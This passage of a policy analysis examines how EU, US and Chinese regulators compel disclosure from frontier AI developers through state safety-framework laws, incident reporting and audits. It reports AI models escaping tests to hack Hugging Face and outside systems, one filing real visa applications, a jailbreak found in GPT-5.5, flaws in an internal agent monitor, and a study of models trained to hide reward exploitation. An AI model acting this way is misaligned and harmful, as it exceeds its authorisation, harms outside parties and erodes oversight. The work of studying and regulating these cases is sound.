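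California could answer that xAI had more than a year to withdraw its old models, though *Reilly*, which doesn't bind courts in California, suggests that disclosing or leaving the market is not a meaningful choice. The state could also argue that the data behind a 2023 model is worth little to a competitor now. That argument is persuasive only if xAI has stopped using the data, and developers have good reason to reuse data that works well. A legislature could avoid this dispute by covering only models released after the law passes, or by letting developers redact trade secrets, as California's later law on frontier models, SB 53, does.

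### Telling the regulator instead

A trade secret remains secret if the regulator keeps it confidential, so confidential disclosure removes most of the takings problem and lets the government ask for much more. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, and national authorities can ask the office to obtain information for them. The documentation covers where the training data came from, how the developer selected and cleaned it and trained the model, and how much computation the training used, much of which a public summary would leave out.

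Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request these documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write. The Commission could presumably use this power to obtain the list of scraped domains that OpenAI replaced with general categories in its public summary.

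The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also start a request if it gives good reasons and at least a third of its members agree, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. This matters because the panel may notice a danger that the Commission would prefer not to pursue.

Article 78 requires officials and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, in the information they receive. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must guard it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it when they no longer need it. An exception taken from the EU's trade-secrets directive covers matters such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. The Commission can share confidential information with a foreign regulator if an agreement guarantees that the regulator will protect it.

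Developers send documents through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission runs to keep them confidential. Members of the scientific panel sign declarations of confidentiality. Confidentiality is harder to maintain when the Commission wants to fine a company, because the company has a right to see the evidence, which may contain a rival's secrets. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, rules in force since 10 August 2026 cover this situation for general-purpose models. Rijo reports that a separate October draft, for certain AI systems, would let the accused company see the file only through outside advisers.

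### The first requests under Article 91

The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice. The office had held them with developers for about a year before it had the power to compel answers.

News reports date the first formal requests from late August to October. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, gives a consistent date of 24 August. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The requests that some later articles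 place in October appear to be follow-up questions.

In one of the two tracks of its August requests, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

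The Commission sent its safety questions only to some of the developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked whether they run models in environments from which the models cannot escape. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models gained access to three outside organisations.

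The Commission did not at first name any recipient. In October Virkkunen told journalists that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Constantin, citing Euronews, adds that both American companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

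The Act sets no standard deadline, so each request has its own. If a developer does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and the developer then risks a fine if it still does not answer. OpenAI and Anthropic answered, and by November the Commission had asked them for more information, including the number of incidents, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

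In early December a spokesperson said that the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission has thus used the power to get answers from companies whose voluntary documents had not satisfied it. Only the Commission and the companies know whether those answers are any good.

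The scope of the Commission's questions is also disputed. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Article 91 covers only information needed to assess compliance with the Act, so a developer could argue that the Commission can't ask about exempt work. The Commission's best reply is probably that a developer must assess the risks of a model it sells, and that an escape during testing is evidence about those risks. The Commission also can't decide whether an activity was exempt without knowing something about it, the same circularity that arises with trade secrets.

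### American and Chinese alternatives

The United States briefly had a compulsory system of its own. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government, along with who held the model weights. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president survey industries important to national defence. The act protects information submitted in confidence, and officials who wilfully reveal it can go to prison.

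Critics objected that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure supplies of materials and equipment, not to supervise software companies continuously. The Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports in 2024, but the proposal depended on President Biden's executive order, which any later president could revoke. President Trump did so in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

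Trump's executive order of June 2026 tells federal agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers can submit frontier models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The administration reportedly considered making reviews mandatory but dropped the idea. Agencies could learn more from the model itself than from a developer's description of it, but a developer that expects a bad result can decline to submit it. A careful developer would also want a written promise of secrecy, because the Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that a general criminal law against officials revealing trade secrets did not by itself create a reasonable expectation of confidentiality.

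China's 2023 interim measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public. When authorities inspect a service, Article 19 requires the provider to explain the source, scale and types of its training data, its rules for labelling the data and how its algorithms work, and to give technical help. Officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

| Route | Compulsory? | What the government receives | Status |
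|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | Yes | Documents and answers on compliance | In use since August 2026 |
| US order of 2023 | Yes | Training plans, security measures, test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| US order of June 2026 | No | Early access to the model | In force |
| China's interim measures, Article 19 | Yes, during an inspection | Explanations of training data and algorithms | In force since August 2023 |

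On paper, China's Article 19 resembles the EU's Article 91 quite closely. But a developer can challenge the Commission in independent EU courts, while a Chinese company has much less chance of resisting a regulator. Chinese authorities also use the same measures to police political content, so the information serves purposes that a European or American legislature could not lawfully adopt.

### Demands for business records in the United States

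The Fourth Amendment also limits American officials. It bars unreasonable searches and protects business records as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that made hoteliers show their guest registers to any police officer who asked or risk jail. The Court ruled that hoteliers must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they face punishment for refusing it.

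A regulator can fairly easily avoid a Fourth Amendment problem by issuing a written demand and letting the company object to a judge before any penalty applies. Courts usually enforce such demands if they are within the agency's powers, reasonably specific and relevant to its purpose. *Patel* recognised an exception to this right to object for closely regulated industries, but the Court listed only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. It held that hotels do not qualify despite centuries of regulation, so AI developers almost certainly don't either.

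Regular reports raise a slightly different problem because a company must send them even when no one suspects it of wrongdoing. The Supreme Court upheld a duty on banks to report large cash transactions in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). But in 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that required home-rental platforms to hand over details about their hosts every month, because the judge thought the city was demanding far more than it had shown it needed. A duty to report a frontier model's safety tests looks more like the bank rule, while a duty to send every user's conversations to an agency would resemble the New York law and be considerably more intrusive.

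### What confidentiality costs

Confidential disclosure can leave the public almost as ignorant as before. It was weeks before the public had official confirmation that OpenAI and Anthropic had received the Commission's requests, and the companies' replies remain private. In the United States, a journalist cannot get trade secrets through a freedom of information request. Without access to what companies disclose, outside scientists cannot check the officials' work.

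A regulator can reduce this drawback by publishing its conclusions and keeping the underlying material secret. The pesticide law after 1978 is a useful precedent. A regulator following it would publish a language model's main safety results and keep the data mixture confidential. Some results would still be too dangerous to release in full, but the regulator could at least say that it had seen them and whether it found them worrying.

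Developers fear that the regulator will fail to keep their secrets safe. Even capable agencies have been breached. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and stole unpublished company results, which traders used to make at least $4.1 million. The best protection is for the regulator to collect less. Officials can read sensitive records on the developer's premises without taking a copy, and they seldom need the model's weights to check a written claim. Article 78 of the EU AI Act therefore sensibly requires officials to request only what is strictly necessary and to delete it afterwards, though a company has little means of confirming the deletion.

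Secrecy also makes it easier for a regulator to grow too close to the companies it supervises. Virkkunen explained that some developers received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. That may be efficient, but outsiders cannot tell whether a developer answered every question or merely won over its supervisors. The scientific panel's power to start requests helps, as does the whistleblower tool that the AI Office has launched, according to Mätzler. Neither would reveal much unless the panel or company staff noticed a problem.

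The shortage of staff is probably the most serious objection. Pisonero Hernández reported before the enforcement powers began that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Even a small office can question many companies, because a request takes little effort to send and the developer does most of the work of answering it. Reading the answers critically takes much longer. An evaluator would need to understand each company's methods well enough to notice what it left out, and the companies can pay people with that expertise far more than the Commission does.

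In November several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers tell the Commission. In their letter, which Uuk summarises, they point out that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. They suggest checking claims about computation and test results in particular. These are good places to start, because officials could compare the computation claims with a cloud provider's records and repeat some of the tests.

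## Published safety plans and incident reports

California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risk, usually called safety frameworks. The states chose this approach instead of writing a standard that regulators could use to judge how developers guard against dangerous models.

The legislatures of California and New York both passed stricter bills first. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He then convened a group of experts to propose an alternative, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He signed SB 53 in 2025. New York's first version of the RAISE Act prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable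 risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that drop this rule and closely follow California's law, and she signed them in March 2026.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

The leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. If a company ignored its framework, critics could complain, and a consumer-protection agency might have argued that the company had deceived its customers. But no official had clear power to make the company follow it.

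The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates that power by requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer decides what to say about each topic, but if it fails to follow what it wrote, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

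Suppose a developer's published safety plan says it will not release a model until two outside teams have tried to get instructions for a biological weapon from it. No statute requires even one team. But if the developer releases the model after only one team has tried, the attorney general can sue and needs to prove only that the company broke its promise, not that the model is dangerous or that two was the right number. This is much easier to prove for a government with few technical staff.

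SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but not failures to follow the framework. A company that fails to follow its framework because it honestly misread it still violates the law, although the misreading might reduce the penalty, which depends on severity.

A large developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. Readers can compare this report with the framework and ask whether the developer did what it said it would.

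The law covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. A framework therefore does not have to mention fraud, bias or a chatbot's effect on a suicidal teenager.

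### Three statutes and a European code

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) cover the same ten topics and use almost the same definitions. The nearest European equivalent is the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

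| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a plan | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
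| Contents | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | How it "handles" the same topics, "in detail" | As in California | Measurable risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, forecasts of when models will reach the next, and who is responsible |
| What the developer may withhold from the public | Trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same | Same, but auditors see the full text | Sensitive commercial and security details; the AI Office sees the full plan |
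| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; plans and audits January 2028 | AI Act duties August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | Fines under the AI Act: 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer that redacts its plan must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is a sensible compromise, but California assigns nobody to check the redactions routinely, whereas Illinois will let its auditors do so.

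A developer with a frontier model but revenue below $500 million must still publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three statutes apply only to large developers. A start-up with billions in investment and few customers could therefore keep quiet about an incident without risking one of these fines.

The European plan also has a different legal role. In the American states, the attorney general enforces what the company wrote, so a company that promises little can have few obligations. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can therefore find a signatory's plan inadequate even if the signatory has followed it perfectly.

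### Vague plans

A developer could write in its framework that it "uses expert judgement to identify dangerous capabilities and applies proportionate safeguards". With nine more sentences like that, the framework would say something about every topic on California's list. The attorney general could argue that the framework doesn't comply because it doesn't really describe how the developer does anything. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail, and a court might hesitate to invent one.

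New York's attorney general has a better argument against the same document because the state's act includes the words "in detail". The state has created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements. That office could, for instance, specify what a description of a threshold must contain.

Vague promises also protect the developer later. A company will almost never clearly break a promise of "proportionate safeguards", whereas it could clearly break a promise to use two outside teams, so the law exposes precise companies to more legal risk than evasive ones. Business customers and insurers may want specifics, and the report on each model has to describe actual assessments and results, but a lawyer advising a nervous developer would probably still cut numbers out of the framework.

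### Weakened plans

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that gives novices substantial help with a biological attack. A week before launch, it finds that its new model gives such help, and a competitor has just released a similar model. The developer replaces the promise with a statement that it will weigh such risks against the benefits, and launches on schedule.

SB 53 doesn't forbid this. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. The 30 days appear to run from the change, so for almost a month after the launch, the public could be reading a plan the company had already abandoned. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

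The developer would still have to summarise the biological test and its result in its report on the new model, due by the launch, so it could not lawfully omit the failure. If it told customers in the meantime that it was following its published plan, it would risk making a false statement. It would also have to publish a written explanation of the change, which would be embarrassing if the reason was that a competitor had done it first. A simple improvement would be to make any weakening of the plan take effect only after it is published, so that critics and officials could respond before the release.

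Under the European code, a developer must give the AI Office an updated framework within five business days of confirming it. The office could then ask why the company now accepts a risk it considered unacceptable a month earlier, and the AI Act's duty to reduce risk would support that question.

### The complaint against OpenAI

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation that a developer had broken its own plan. It alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The new model had reached the "high" level, but according to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not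 appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly a model's ability to work by itself for long periods. The Midas Project answered that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

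SB 53 does not specify whose interpretation of a framework counts. If the developer's interpretation counts, it could explain away almost any breach by announcing what it had meant. If a court asks how an ordinary informed reader would understand the text, OpenAI's clarification would be useful evidence but not decisive. A judge might also resolve doubts in favour of a company facing a penalty, which would be fair to that company but would reward careless drafting. If the clarification actually changed the rule, OpenAI arguably had to publish an amended framework and justify the change.

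Nobody has publicly tested these arguments in court. Only the attorney general can sue, and his office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty seems to have become public since. Officials may have found no breach, may still be investigating, or may never have started, and no one outside the government, including the Midas Project, can force them to act. Still, the group could make a specific allegation only because OpenAI had published a specific rule, and OpenAI had to answer the allegation in public.

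### Which incidents a developer must report

A plan describes what a developer intends to do, so the three states also require reports when something goes badly wrong. They define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
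3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

These are high thresholds. Foreign spies could copy the weights of the world's most capable model, and the theft alone would not meet the first definition because nobody would have been hurt yet. Only the fourth definition covers a warning sign that has caused no harm, and it requires deception.

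The European code covers more events. Its signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including the theft of weights, even if no one is injured.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as New York | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
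| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What officials must publish or pass on | Yearly anonymised summary, from January 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary, from January 2028 | Yearly anonymised summary, from January 2029 | No regular public summary |

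If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in all three states must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The yearly summaries go to the legislature and the governor, and they must not reveal trade secrets or anything that would endanger security. There are so few frontier developers that officials will have trouble describing an incident in any detail without identifying the developer, so the summaries may well contain little information.

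Anyone, including a victim, can report an incident to the state, though officials don't have to review reports from the public. Large developers must also send a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally, normally every three months. California and Illinois protect certain safety staff who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Officials might therefore learn of a near miss without an incident report, but only if the developer included it in an assessment or an employee told them.

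### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

A less violent case became public in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

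| Incident | SB 53 | RAISE Act and SB 315, had they been in force | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models hack Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Probably not | Probably, unless an exemption for testing applies |
| Anthropic models enter outside systems | Probably not | Probably not | Probably for the serious breaches, with the same doubt |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | No | No | Probably not |

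Only SB 53 was in force in the United States at the time. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the Hugging Face hack to fall below the law's reporting threshold. This reading seems correct. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the harm was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth definition could apply, and it requires a model to deceive its developer. The models arguably subverted their developer's controls and showed an increased risk when they broke out of a test and attacked a real company, but breaking through a security barrier doesn't necessarily involve deceiving the people who built it.

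The Anthropic cases don't fit the definition any better. The company's September assessment found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to conceal what they did. The definition requires a report only when a model is deceitful, even though a reckless model may be just as dangerous. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their 72-hour deadline would not have led to a report either.

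Attacks on real companies seem to count as serious cybersecurity breaches under the European code, but the AI Act's exemption for testing before release might excuse a developer from reporting them. In November, the Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which suggests that incident reports had not given it complete information.

The authorities learned of these cases largely because the companies chose to tell them or the public. Hoefer notes that Anthropic reported the visa applications to the government. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, but these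 are voluntary.

The October practices might not stay entirely voluntary. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose to comply this way would violate SB 53 if it failed to follow the guidance. The October practices may not qualify, but the provision would let a state enforce guidance that the federal government only recommends, much as it enforces a company's own plan.

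OpenAI responded to the hack by asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It said the state should expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The industry would now struggle to argue that a somewhat lower reporting threshold is intolerable.

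That threshold needs to be set carefully, because models misbehave all the time in tests designed to find misbehaviour, and an office that received every example would soon stop reading them. The legislature could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a system whose owner is outside the company and not taking part in the test. That would cover the Hugging Face hack and leave out failures that stay inside the laboratory. It would not require anyone to decide whether the model was being deceptive. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring a report within 72 hours of certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, considers the narrower law a mistake, according to Pho.

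### Low ambition and later rules

Critics object that developers who write their own standards will choose ones they can easily meet. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 a company has to "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not break it. Competition could make this worse. If one developer's undemanding plan attracts no lawsuit, its rivals have little legal reason to keep theirs stricter, and the law lets them loosen their plans and explain the change afterwards.

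Defenders answer that legislators do not yet know what a good standard would contain. Brookings presents SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future regulation without halting the technology's development. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with a dozen co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents the law as a way to ease the dilemma between legislating too early and waiting too long. On this view, the state should let developers design their own precautions, make them disclose the evidence, and use what it learns to write better rules. One of the co-authors has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, so they know the subject firsthand but are not entirely disinterested.

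This defence is reasonable if the documents can be compared. All the plans must cover the same ten topics, so a legislator can see, for example, which companies use outside evaluators before release and which only say they might. Developers must also explain how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's best practices. As those standards improve, a company that ignores them will have to say so publicly or publish an evasive answer. Illinois will also require the risk assessment summaries to be machine-readable, which should make comparison easier.

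Published safety plans are comparable only in outline. Each developer chooses its own tests and decides for itself what counts as dangerous, so two companies may both report that a model is below their "high" threshold and mean different things. A state would learn more if it required a few common tests in addition to each company's own. Those tests would date quickly, so officials would have to replace them often.

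The defence also assumes that the important evidence reaches the government. Ziosi accepts that California will need to ensure developers report enough information on serious incidents. The state's first annual summary, due in January 2027, has to cover only incidents that meet the statutory definition, so the Office of Emergency Services could lawfully leave out the Hugging Face hack.

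## Independent audits

A government that relies on developers' plans and incident reports learns mostly what the developers choose to write down. In an independent audit, someone from outside the company compares its conduct with a stated standard and reports a conclusion. This gives people who can't see the records evidence beyond the developer's own claims.

Companies also use the word "audit" for looser arrangements. When a developer tests its own model, the testers may be excellent, but they work for the company that wants to launch it. In an invited evaluation, outsiders test the model on terms the developer accepts. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 this way in spring 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting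 round the model's safeguards on a range of dangerous requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release. In a government inspection, by contrast, officials decide what to examine and the company may not refuse. In a compulsory audit, a private body usually does the examining, but the law determines what question the audit must answer and guarantees access.

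### What an examiner can see

| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Dangerous answers and ways round the safeguards | Abilities the model doesn't show when tested | Leaks of working jailbreaks |
| The model's internal workings | Knowledge hidden behind refusals, and some hidden goals | What staff knew and whether they acted on it | Theft of the weights |
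| Staff and records | Broken promises, unpublished tests, unreleased models | Problems that nobody noticed or recorded | Leaks of research methods |

An examiner who can only send queries to a model can prove it has a weakness by finding one. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists, because a different phrasing might have exposed it or the model might have detected the test.

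An examiner who has the model's weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt would alter the answer, and have a computer search for prompts that defeat the safeguards. The examiner can also retrain a copy until it stops refusing requests, then measure knowledge that the refusals would otherwise hide.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how much auditors benefit from access beyond queries. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automated system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find the problem. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send queries, failed. One failure doesn't prove that queries are never enough, and the successful teams were helped considerably by the training data, which outside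 examiners seldom see.

Auditors can use records and interviews to investigate questions that no test of a model can settle, such as whether managers overruled a safety team or whether the company ran the two outside tests it promised. Records also cover models that only employees can use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions a three-week exercise inside OpenAI in which two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. An outsider with an ordinary ChatGPT account could not have examined that system.

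Each examiner is also another target for thieves. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May someone probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it counts both incidents as near misses. A developer can reduce the danger by requiring examiners to work on its premises and equipment. Examiners can run queries and inspect most records this way without much loss, though the arrangement gives the developer some control over their tools.

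### METR inside Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors may develop AI with dangerous abilities before its safeguards or regulators are ready.

In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, though no law required it to. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

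METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the data included scores for unreleased models, but that METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

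METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025 and got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

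The evaluators also drew on evidence they could not publish. Most of them estimated the speed-up at a factor of about two, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the assessment. The redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said the information could help other developers accelerate. That is plausible, since competitors would want a description of how to do AI research faster, and spreading it could worsen the danger METR was studying. Still, the public had hoped to stop relying on Anthropic's judgement, and the redactions mean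 it has to rely on METR's instead.

METR's access to the private risk report still revealed what no public document could have. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version put the central estimate just below two and noted that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

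The terms of such examinations can change from one to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of a different part of the same risk report, was based only on the company's internal text. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. In the November assessment, METR had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Without this modest right, a reader might have taken the thin public evidence for all the evidence there was.

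Anthropic could also decline requests. Midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It may have had a good reason, but a voluntary examiner can do little about such a refusal except report it.

### The two examinations in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require outside examination, and more of it for larger companies. Its definitions measure revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and count affiliated companies together.

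| Tier | Who belongs to it | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Large | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Yearly compliance audit and ongoing assessment by a licensed body |

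The spending test covers companies that the state laws would regulate lightly. A laboratory that has $100 million in sales and spends $3 billion on computing falls below California's revenue threshold for large developers, but the bill would require it to have an annual audit.

In the compliance audit, third-party auditors check whether the developer has substantially followed its own published safety framework. The developer must provide the materials, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may forbid note-taking and require the auditors to read sensitive files on its premises. The auditors describe any material departures from the framework and assess whether the managers responsible for the framework have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditors' report.

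The bill is unclear about how much of that report the government sees. One clause gives only the redacted version to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the system. Another requires developers to send that official an unredacted copy of anything they redact. Congress should settle this before the bill passes, because a regulator with only the redacted text would be in much the same position as METR's readers.

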